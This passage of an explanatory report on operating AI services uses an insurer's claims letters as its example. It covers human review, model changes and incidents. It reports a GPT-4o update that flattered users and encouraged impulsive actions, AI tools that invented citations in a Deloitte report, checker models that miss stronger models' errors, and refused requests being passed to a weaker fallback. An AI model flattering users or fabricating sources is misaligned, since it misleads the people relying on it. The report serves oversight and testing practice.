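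For the insurer, the greater drawback is having four more copies of each policyholder's details. A thief could steal any of them, and staff have to find them all when someone is entitled to have their data deleted. Too much detail also makes a log harder to use. Naik and colleagues note that large amounts of data without clear meaning are difficult to interpret in an audit. An investigator reading thousands of lines about the timing of network calls may miss the one that lists clauses 4.1 to 4.7.

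Engineers often control these costs by keeping only a sample of traces. Keeping one trace in ten is enough to measure how fast the service runs, but it would lose the records of about 180 of the 200 fallback letters each month, and nobody can know in advance which letters will lead to a complaint. The insurer should keep a short route record for every letter and sample only the bulky technical detail.

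## Which outputs should a person review, and does review catch errors?

Handler 207 spent seven minutes on the letter about the flooded kitchen before approving it, but it still left out the exception for hidden leaks. The log can show that a person looked at the draft, but the review didn't help the policyholder. Few operators can carefully review every output, so they have to choose which ones to review, and they should measure how many errors those reviews catch.

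### Which outputs are high-stakes?

An output is high-stakes if it can seriously affect someone's health, money, rights, liberty or safety. To rank outputs by stakes, an operator can ask how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the affected person could get it corrected. The answers depend on the setting as well as the task. For example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the risks of emergency, urgent and chronic care when considering which medical records an AI system needs before it renews a prescription.

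The right to appeal offers little protection against errors that hide the grounds for appealing, such as the missing exception, because a policyholder will complain only if something in the letter looks wrong.

The insurer might rank its letters as follows. Handlers already read every draft, so the last column covers a second reading by a senior reviewer.

| Letter | Harm if wrong | Can the insurer undo it? | Can the policyholder get it corrected? | Second reading |
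|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a missing document | A short delay | Yes, with another letter | Yes, by telephone | A small random sample |
| Confirms payment in full | A wrong amount | Usually | Yes, by comparing the amount with the bill | After sending, from a sample |
| Refuses all or part of a claim under an exclusion | Loss of money the policyholder was owed | Only if somebody notices in time | Often not, because the error may be invisible | Before sending, if a trigger selects it |
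| Refuses temporary housing after a fire | A family has nowhere to live | No | Too slowly to help | Before sending, always |

The reviewers read the few letters in the last row separately, and the figures below leave them out.

### How many errors does each kind of review catch?

Only a review before release can stop a wrong letter from going out, but it delays every letter it covers. A review after release delays nobody, and reviewers can still correct some mistakes, such as a payment that was €50 short, and search the log for other letters with the same mistake. But it comes too late for a policyholder who has already paid for new cupboards.

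The insurer must also decide which letters to read. A *random sample* gives every letter the same chance of selection, so the insurer can use it to estimate how often letters are wrong overall. A *trigger* selects letters with a warning sign, such as low confidence, disagreement between models or a fallback.

Suppose that 3% of the 10,000 letters are still wrong after the handlers approve them. The senior reviewers can read 1,000 letters a month and spot 70% of the errors in what they read. If they pick letters at random, they catch

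1,000 × 3% × 70% = 21 errors.

If a trigger selects letters that are wrong 12% of the time, they catch

1,000 × 12% × 70% = 84 errors.

The trigger makes the same reviewers four times as productive, yet most of the 300 wrong letters still reach policyholders:

| What the reviewers read | Wrong letters among them | Caught | Read but missed | Never read again | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
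| 1,000 at random | 30 | 21 | 9 | 270 | 279 |
| 1,000 chosen by the trigger | 120 | 84 | 36 | 180 | 216 |
| The same 1,000, with perfect reviewers | 120 | 120 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| All 10,000 | 300 | 210 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

All these figures apply only if the reviewers read the letters before the insurer sends them. If they read them afterwards, all 300 go out and the insurer has to send corrections to 84 people.

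Reviewing more letters helps only if people keep reading carefully. Suppose the insurer doubles the quota to 2,000 letters, 4% of the second thousand are wrong, and the hurried reviewers catch 40% of errors instead of 70%. They catch 64 of the 160 errors, 20 fewer than before. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they do so in 2% of the correct letters they read, random review at the original quota removes 21 errors but adds 19, which hardly justifies the expense. Reviewing the letters selected by the trigger removes 84 errors and adds 18.

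### Choosing a trigger

In the insurer's earlier test of 200 fallback drafts, the checking model flagged 14, of which 8 (57%) cited the wrong clause, compared with about 3% of the drafts it passed. On these figures, a flag from the checker is an excellent trigger for human review. Use of the fallback is a poor trigger once the checker has passed the draft, because such letters are wrong about as often as letters in general. Good triggers tend to select few letters, though, so the insurer would have to add weaker ones to fill 1,000 review places, which might lower the average error rate among the selected letters to 12%.

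A second model also can't flag the mistakes it shares with the first. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* mentions this as a limit on using a model to choose which answers to patients' questions a person should review.

Breast screening offers a rare way to measure what a trigger misses, because some cancers that nobody spotted at one screening are found before the next. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined a system that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 92.7% had the top score, compared with only 40.0% of the 305 cancers that appeared between screenings. Some of those 305 may not have been visible earlier, but the gap suggests that testing a trigger on errors people have already caught can overstate how many errors it catches. The insurer would make this mistake if it tested its trigger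 only on letters that handlers had corrected.

A trigger for review can also change when the software or the incoming images change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography system. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on those found between screenings. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites and needed to reset the threshold because the incoming images differed from the earlier ones.

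The insurer should therefore reserve some reviews for random letters. If it spends 800 reviews a month on letters the trigger selects and 200 on a random sample of the rest, reviewers catch about 70 errors a month instead of 84, but the insurer learns how often unflagged letters are wrong. The sample would turn up only about three errors a month, so the insurer needs several months of results to estimate that rate, and the estimate must allow for errors that reviewers miss.

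The choice of which outputs to review should depend on how serious an error would be as well as how likely it is. A letter with a 2% chance of wrongly costing somebody €10,000 has an expected cost of €200, while one with a 12% chance of a €100 mistake has an expected cost of €12. The first letter should get the reviewer's time, even though no warning sign would flag it.

### Do reviewers notice errors in what they read?

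The 70% is the least certain number in the calculation because it depends on how people behave when a machine has already produced a plausible answer. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. Triggers may make the second error more likely, because a handler can assume that an unflagged letter is safe.

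*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures don't carry over to a working clinic, let alone to an insurer. They do suggest that bad advice can mislead even experienced staff. If the insurer's reviewers spotted 40% of errors instead of 70%, the trigger would catch 48 wrong letters instead of 84.

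Studies of language models show a similar but weaker pattern. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists. Much of the benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own view. Neither trial showed that a doctor working with the model did better than the model alone.

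*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. To improve on a strong model, a reviewer has to overrule it when it is wrong and accept its output when it is right, and people are evidently not very good at telling which is which.

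Some evidence suggests that doctors don't simply copy a chatbot's output. In a trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, researchers tested whether they could tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had used the chatbot's assessment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that they did little better than chance, and treats this as compelling evidence that the doctors weren't copying. That seems a little strong, because doctors could occasionally adopt a wrong suggestion without changing their notes enough for this test to detect. But the trial took place in real clinics, where doctors can question the patient and have their reputations at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

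*Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier research which found that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. The research also found that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. So the senior reviewer should read the claim and write down which clauses apply before opening the draft. This takes longer, but a reviewer who went through the whole policy might have found clause 4.8, while one who started from the draft would probably have checked only that the letter described clause 4.7 correctly.

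### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women tested a whole division of work between radiologists and AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software first scored the images for risk, then two radiologists read the high-risk ones and one radiologist read the rest. The software also gave the radiologists advice as they read, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

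*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that false alarms did not rise significantly. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference could be due to chance.

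At least one radiologist read every image in this trial, and the software only selected the images where a second reading would help most, so the trial is not evidence for taking people out of the process. The insurer's arrangement is similar, since a handler deals with every letter and a senior reviewer checks a selected thousand. But the Swedish software did one narrow task for specialists who do that task all day, so the insurer can't assume that its own trigger works as well.

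The insurer can copy the trial's method. The trial assigned women to the two groups at random and counted the cancers that screening had missed as well as those it had found. For three months, the insurer could assign claims at random to the trigger or to ordinary sampling. Experts who don't know which group a letter came from could then reread some letters from both, including letters that no reviewer had opened.

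Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and used the AI as a third reader whose result they couldn't see, so they couldn't defer to it. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This combination did better than the usual two readers, but it saves no reading time.

### Utah's acne pilot

In Utah, a pilot that began in October 2026 will gradually take doctors out of most decisions. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments that go on the skin, for adults without severe acne, and can choose only from approved treatment plans. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

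1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions by itself, and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review a sample once a week.

The choice of task is sensible because a wrong acne cream seldom does lasting harm and the patient can stop using it. Each loosening of the review still needs justification. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two clinicians agree, and whether the disagreements involved a slightly different cream or a missed allergy. If the clinicians saw the recommendation before deciding, automation bias may have raised the figure.

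Utah asks for much of the missing information. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks applicants to propose benchmarks for moving to the next phase and a procedure for returning to an earlier one if results get worse. The state expects public reports to include the results that triggered each phase change and to compare AI–human disagreement with disagreement between humans, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

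Before the first step, the comparison with human disagreement should use judgments from doctors who haven't seen the app's choice. Even then, 100 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. If one prescription in 200 were seriously wrong, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients received one. Moving on could still be justified if a daily review catches mistakes while they are easy to fix. Nolla would need to show that its doctors can reach a patient within a day and that they notice errors when they look for them.

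The second step gives up more oversight. With 500 patients, the chance of seeing no such case falls to 8%, which is more reassuring. But some problems take weeks to appear, so Nolla should follow up with those patients before it reduces the review to a sample. The sample size also matters. If doctors read 50 prescriptions a week and spot 70% of errors, they would catch a serious fault that affects one prescription in 200 about once every six weeks. A trigger for reviewing unusual cases would help, as it does for the letters.

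Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of doctors overseeing the pilot, so the review is not fully independent. That is normal for a company's own quality control, but someone outside the company should at least check a sample before the review becomes less strict.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has longer stages. Doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Eleven of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members still signed a letter objecting to the pilot (2026), according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months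 or years. A high rate of agreement between doctors and the AI wouldn't answer this objection. If doctors check only whether the AI renewed the right drug at the right dose, they can agree with it every time and still miss that a patient should no longer be taking the drug.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system behind its rules for jobseekers on welfare. Deloitte delivered the final report on 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist asked both organisations about footnotes that cited nonexistent academic works. An outside researcher had spotted them, according to Fortune (2025).

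Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance in a letter on 2 September that, after finishing the analysis, its team had used two AI tools for "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. Staff had reviewed the output, but "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified". One of the tools, MyAssist, ran on two different OpenAI models. The letter doesn't identify which tool or model made which mistake.

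The client's checks didn't catch the problem either. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of faults, covering broken links and page numbers, three days before delivery. The timetable allowed one day for the department's comments and one for Deloitte's corrections. People on both sides were checking how the footnotes looked, but searching for the cited titles would have exposed the invented ones. The final report had more than 140 footnotes, and looking them all up would have taken about 12 hours at five minutes each.

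Deloitte's first correction was also hasty. On the day of the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. It replaced six references to a nonexistent book with references to a single chapter of a real one, but gave no page numbers, so readers still couldn't find the passage meant to support any of the six claims. Five days later the department passed on news of a worse error, a quotation in the report attributed to a judge and cited to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The order contained neither the quotation nor those paragraphs.

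Disclosure failed separately. The department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but not for these tasks. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), denied this in a letter of 8 September, writing that "at no point" had anyone told it that AI was responsible. It added that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. In its covering letter for the corrected report, sent on 26 September, Deloitte mentioned a new passage disclosing the AI tool for code analysis, but no such passage about the tools that had handled the citations and caused the errors.

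In October Deloitte's chief executive apologised, writing that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This seems to conflict with the September letter, according to which staff had reviewed the output in line with their training. Perhaps they did a review, but not the one the firm's rules required. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published another corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

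The AI's output was legal evidence in advice to a government, but Deloitte seems to have judged the risk by the task it gave the AI, formatting footnotes, which sounds harmless. An operator should rank the risk of the finished output, including every small change a model makes to it. In the letter service, the checking model changes only a clause number, but that number can determine whether somebody gets paid.

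### What reviewers need

Reviewers need enough time to check each letter against the policy. At ten minutes a letter, 1,000 letters take 167 hours, about a month's work for one full-time person. Allowing only three minutes would save the insurer 117 hours, but nobody can compare a letter with a policy that quickly. To reduce the hours, the insurer would do better to review half as many letters than to cut the time for each.

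Reviewers also need evidence other than what the model selected. The handler of the kitchen letter saw only a clause that the search had found, so a senior reviewer should have the whole policy and claim file.

*Authority to refuse* means that a reviewer can hold a letter without a manager's permission and can question the decision as well as the wording. In the kitchen case, the most useful thing the reviewer could have done was ask the handler whether the leak was hidden. Reviewers lose this authority in practice if the insurer sets a target for letters approved per hour, because every refusal then counts against them.

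The insurer has to measure reviewers' performance, or the 70% is just a guess. It can mix 20 letters with known errors into a reviewer's monthly pile and remove them before anything goes out. A reviewer who finds 14 scores 70%, but with so few letters the true rate could be from 48% to 85%. After six months and 120 letters, the same score would narrow the range to 61% to 77%. The insurer should also include correct letters, to count how many the reviewer spoils. It can then compare ways of working, for example by testing whether reviewers find more errors when they write down the relevant clauses first.

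### Does review only shift the blame?

Some critics see human review as a way to have somebody to blame. The company saves money by letting a machine write the letters, puts an employee's name on each one, and can blame that employee for approving any that are wrong. This is a fair description of a review without time, evidence or authority. The expected error rate also supports the criticism. The insurer's reviewers will miss 36 wrong letters a month even when they perform exactly as expected, so it would be unjust to discipline anyone for approving one of them.

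Operators can prevent much of this by settling responsibility in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its service. Nolla's terms may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The agreement doesn't settle how responsibility is divided between Nolla and a doctor who approved a bad prescription. The insurer could settle this for its own staff by stating in writing what share of errors it expects reviewers to miss, holding reviewers responsible for following the agreed steps, and accepting responsibility itself for the errors that get through.

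A useful test of review is whether the insurer fixes the cause of the mistakes its reviewers find. If it only corrects the letter, reviewers will catch the same errors next month and miss about as many as before. Tracing the errors to the search that skipped clause 4.8 and repairing that search also prevents errors in the 9,000 letters that no senior reviewer reads.

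## How should a new model or version be tested before it enters the product?

Once the insurer repairs the search so that it finds clause 4.8, the drafting model receives more text. Most letters should improve, but a long claim file that used to fit within the fallback model's input limit may now lose its last page. A new model version can have similar side effects in parts of the service that nobody changed, so the insurer has to test the whole service as well as the new part.

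### Why a better part can make a worse product

Suppose a developer offers the insurer a drafting model that makes 40% fewer errors. The insurer wrote the checking model's instructions around the old drafter's typical mistakes, so the checker misses more of the new one's:

| | Old drafter | New drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Share the checker catches | 80% | 50% |
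| Wrong drafts that reach the handler | 20 | 30 |

The better drafter gives handlers 50% more wrong letters. To break even, the checker would have to catch two-thirds of the new model's errors.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's answers and found that errors by strong models were harder to detect than errors by weak ones. With GPT-4o as the checker, the gap between a small and a larger Gemma 2 model shrank by 75.7%. The gap did not reverse, so a result like the one in the table probably also needs a checker that is either tuned to the old drafter or very weak. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every mathematical step it checked as correct and could not identify stronger models' errors.

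Errors also arise when one stage hands its work to the next. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) split mathematics problems into stages and let each stage see only the previous stage's output. Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of the problems this way, and 55.5% when every stage could also see the original problem. A newer model, Gemma 4 12B, solved 86.5% in a single call but still lost 37 points when the work was handed between stages. In one pipeline, telling the stage that listed the numbers to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut Gemma 3's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. These were small open models, and larger ones may lose less. But a new model that summarises claim files more briefly could pass its own test and still leave out a fact the next model needs.

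Choosing the best model for each stage doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) tested this approach in a system that designs optical chips. Only the first stage improved, and the overall success rate did not. One later stage did worse than when any single model handled every stage, because the models' outputs didn't fit together. Adding components can also lower performance. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a small Llama agent scored highest with tool use alone, and adding other components lowered its score by roughly 30%.

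Fallback models need their own safety tests. Schmalbach notes that OpenRouter can switch to a fallback when the first model refuses a request because of its content. The fallback then receives the requests that most need strong safeguards, even if its own are weaker than the first model's.

### Checkers change too

A new version of the checking model can also fail in ways that an average hides. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models as graders of research proposals. After the move from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the grader gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading a few of them would not have noticed the problem. On code reviews, the same version could still tell good work from bad, which is a reason to test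 a checker on the operator's own material.

Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 calls on examples of known quality, followed by a response that depends on how the scores change. If all the scores have moved up or down together, the operator can adjust the pass mark. If the examples now rank in a different order, the operator has to score everything again. If the scores have bunched together, the operator shouldn't use the new version.

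*PromptOps* (2026) points out that a checker can also become less reliable without changing, because the answers it reads have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) offers a way to tell the two cases apart. The operator keeps a fixed set of items that people have graded and regularly has the checker grade them. If the checker's scores on these items change, the checker itself must have changed.

### What a version name fixes

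When an operator calls a model by an alias instead of a fixed snapshot, the model's developer, not the operator, decides when the product changes. Google Cloud's *Model versions*, for example, describes aliases that automatically point to the newest stable Gemini model.

In Schmalbach's contract-summary example, the fictional company Northstar tested its tool through an alias, "contract-pro-latest", which then pointed to the version of 2 March 2026. The version of 18 April, which summarises exceptions more aggressively, later produced a summary that omitted an exception and described a duty to compensate the other party as unconditional. The route record also listed the six passages the model had received, so Northstar could check whether one of them contained the exception, then give the same six to the March version. Northstar needs this comparison because it can tell from the record only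 that the version had changed, not that the change caused the omission. If the March version also leaves out the exception, the cause lies elsewhere.

Northstar could pin the March snapshot, add a test for such exceptions, or have a separate step extract them. Pinning is quickest, but it only postpones the problem until the developer retires the snapshot. The test is more useful because Northstar can run it on every later version.

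Even a pinned snapshot can behave differently if its host changes something other than the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of bugs in 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 although customers had changed nothing. The insurer should therefore rerun a few of its tests every week, even when it plans no changes.

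### When the old version disappears

When a developer retires a model, the operator has to switch to another, whether or not the replacement suits its product. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It is due to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests to retired models fail. Hosts may set their own dates, and DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice.

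Switching to an undated alias doesn't avoid a retirement. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether it would be safe to move from a dated GPT-5 mini snapshot to the undated alias. OpenAI now lists the same shutdown date for both. OpenAI also changed its recommended replacements during the notice period. A reply in the thread quoted GPT-5.5 as the successor to GPT-5, but by November OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol.

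Subscribers may get less warning than companies that use the API. According to a user on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI removed GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex subscriptions on 2 June 2026, six days after announcing the removal. The API version remains available until April 2027. One subscriber complained that the newer model used up the allowance about three times as fast. Another had tried the remaining models on the same tasks beforehand and saw no problems.

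When OpenAI retires a base model, customers also lose the models they fine-tuned from it. Anthropic's newest API version rejects requests that set the temperature, so changing only the model's name may not be enough when replacing a retired model. OpenAI has also retired its own testing tool, which is a good reason to keep test cases somewhere the operator controls. Both companies email customers who are actively using a retiring model, but a fallback that hasn't run for months may not count as active, so the insurer should look up its fallback's retirement date itself.

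### The flattering update to GPT-4o

An update can pass its tests and still have to be withdrawn, as OpenAI found in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

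OpenAI's standard tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction.

That reaction was a poor test for this fault, because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which it acknowledges can favour agreeable answers, so the training and the trial were biased in the same direction. An insurer that asked handlers which drafts they preferred could make a similar mistake, because they may prefer a letter without its exceptions, which is shorter and easier to read.

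OpenAI had tested several of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It now believes they may have caused the flattery together, so only a test of the final combination could have caught it.

OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. Such a policy needn't give every uneasy tester a veto. The insurer could ask a tester who has doubts for ten letters that felt wrong, identify what they have in common and measure how often that problem occurs.

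### A change procedure for the letter service

The insurer registers the change by writing down what will change, why, which routes it affects and who must approve it. The approver should be someone other than the person who proposed it. The register should cover instructions as well as models, because a new model may respond differently to old instructions. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends retesting every prompt in the chain when the model changes. The register should also cover search indexes. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advice chatbot whose operator rebuilt its index three times in six weeks without retesting, and the rate of made-up answers on 500 fixed questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%.

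*A team should set the pass marks before seeing any results.* Chishti and colleagues suggest writing measurable rules, testing each kind of risk separately and blocking the change if the new version fails any of the tests. The insurer might allow wrong clauses in at most 3% of letters, but require every letter that relies on an exclusion to mention its exceptions. They tried their method on only 25 prompts and chose the pass marks by intuition, but they found failures in formatted output while database and login code remained stable. A single overall score could have hidden that difference.

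The insurer should rerun all the fixed tests on every route (the small, large and fallback models), with the checker and safety filter switched on and some very long claim files included. It should then compare the results claim by claim. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave three OpenAI models 900 test items, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but on 8.3% of the items the success rate fell by at least 20 points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Xu and Wu chose tests that were fairly hard for the models, so the share of items that get worse may be lower for routine letters.

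The 50 repetitions matter because the insurer can't tell a real change from luck with only one run. Running 200 test claims 50 times each would produce 10,000 drafts per route, as many as the service writes in a month. The insurer could instead run each claim five times, then do more runs only for claims with mixed results.

Averages can also hide changes in individual outcomes. Suppose both versions leave a paragraph blank on 12 of the 200 claims, but only five of those claims are the same. The average is unchanged, but the outcome differs on 14 claims, or 7%. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of changed outcomes on each update and inspecting the affected requests, since some changes may be improvements. It also recommends using a fresh set of test cases alongside the fixed one. Two complete but different letters would count as the same outcome, so the insurer still has to check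 the content.

*Run the old and new versions side by side.* For two weeks both versions draft letters for the same live claims, but handlers see only the old version's drafts. The insurer then needs to grade thousands of pairs, mostly by machine. Verint, whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month, faced this when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, first had people grade a sample of answers to learn how often the automatic grader was wrong. On the company's own questions, the best grader accepted 90.5% of the right answers and 37.5% of the wrong ones. Its scores therefore understate differences between models:

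real difference = difference in scores ÷ (0.905 − 0.375)

A gap of 5 points in the scores means about 9 points in real accuracy. The 37.5% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%, and Verint's method accounts for this. But the formula assumes that the grader catches both models' errors equally well. If stronger models' errors are harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found, the correction will make a strong new model look better than it is. People should therefore grade a separate sample for each finalist.

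Verint rejected two candidates because they couldn't keep to the required output format, and a third because it was too slow. It moved most of the service to Qwen3-32B, which was cheaper and, by its estimate, about 10 points more accurate on the company's own questions. Qwen also had trouble with the format until the team added examples to the prompt.

*Release to a small share, with conditions for reversal.* The new version drafts 5% of the small model's letters, or 400 a month, and senior reviewers read them all before they go out. Suppose reviewers normally find errors in 3% of such letters, or 12 in 400. If the insurer reverses the change when more than 20 letters have errors, it will wrongly reject an equally good version about 1% of the time and catch one with twice the error rate about three-quarters of the time. As with Utah's first 100 patients, this check can miss rare faults. A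 fault that affects one letter in 1,000 has a 67% chance of not appearing in the 400.

Some conditions should trigger a reversal the first time they occur, such as a claim file going to a country the insurer hasn't approved. To reverse the change, the insurer also needs the old version and its instructions to be available. Two weeks of fixed tests, two weeks of running both versions side by side and four weeks of using the new version for 5% of traffic take 56 of the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises before retiring a model. The insurer should therefore start testing replacements before the developer announces a retirement.

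When the model changes, the provenance record needs to list the new version, and the handlers' notice needs a new error rate, because "about 3 in 100" described the old one. A smaller insurer that licenses the service should get the date of the change, the test results and the known drawbacks early enough to test the new version on its own claims. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it now says it will announce subtle updates too.

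An overnight run of the fixed tests should be enough for a change in the wording of a letter that asks for a missing document, and eight weeks is too long. Testing can also be quick for larger changes. Prasad and Arora report that trying out one model at a time at Salesforce, while leaving the others alone, cut the average improvement cycle from 2–3 weeks to 2–3 days. Teams still had to measure the whole product, because a model could meet its own time limit while the complete answer arrived too late. Prasad and Arora don't report whether fewer bad changes got through testing.

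### How much of this can software check?

Paul and Nandy turned technical requirements of the EU's AI Act into 43 automatic checks, which run before release, at release and while the product is in use. They tested the checks on the advice chatbot and a marketing text generator. The checks found all eight problems that a manual audit had found in the chatbot and all four in the generator. Auditing the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing failed checks. The pre-release checks add about 45 minutes.

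Two systems are a small sample, and matching a manual audit can't reveal problems that both methods missed. The company also chooses many of the pass marks, though the software records the reasons for them. The automatic triggers may be the most useful part for the insurer, because a changed index or prompt starts new tests even if nobody considers it a new version. Minor signals lead to automatic tests within four hours, and more serious ones add a human review within 48 hours.

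### When bad letters have already gone out

Suppose the new version passes its tests, but two weeks into the 5% release a reviewer notices that some of its letters omit the deadline for disputing a refusal. The insurer could use a timetable like this one:

| Who | When | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Claims systems manager | Within an hour | Authority to restore the old version and stop the deletion of logs |
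| Handlers and reviewers | The same day | A description of the fault, and an instruction to hold unsent drafts |
| Business customers | Within one working day | The dates and kinds of letter affected, even if the cause is unknown |
| Developer and host | Within two working days | Examples without personal data |
| Policyholders | As soon as the insurer confirms an error in their letter | A corrected letter |

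*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that a large enough shift in a model's behaviour can also require notifying a regulator.

Restoring the old version doesn't recall letters already sent, so the insurer has to search its log for everything the new version drafted. If the new version drafted 5% of letters for two weeks, that is 200 letters. If 60 of those are full or partial refusals of a claim, rereading them at ten minutes each takes 10 hours. If the new version had drafted all the insurer's letters, at 8,000 a month, the same two weeks would have produced 1,200 refusals, which would take 200 hours to reread.

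The insurer should also reread some refusals that the old version drafted in the same weeks. If those omit the deadline too, the new model isn't the cause, and the search has to go further back. When clause 4.8 was missing, for example, a search limited to the fallback model's letters would have overlooked everyone whose letter came from another model.

Each affected policyholder should get a letter that states what was missing and sets a new deadline, counted from the day of the correction. A person should approve the letter, because the models that wrote or passed the first one could repeat the omission. The insurer then adds these claims to its fixed tests, so any later version that omits the deadline fails them before it reaches a policyholder.

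## What do laws and standards require?

A company's legal duties depend on its role in the chain and on what it uses the AI for. The EU's AI Act puts only light duties on a home insurer that uses AI for claims letters, and the United States has no general federal statute on AI. Neither the AI Act nor US federal law requires a company to tell ordinary users which model answered them. When the insurer withdraws a faulty version and writes to the policyholders who were misled, it is mostly following its own procedure, not a law about AI.

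### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendments

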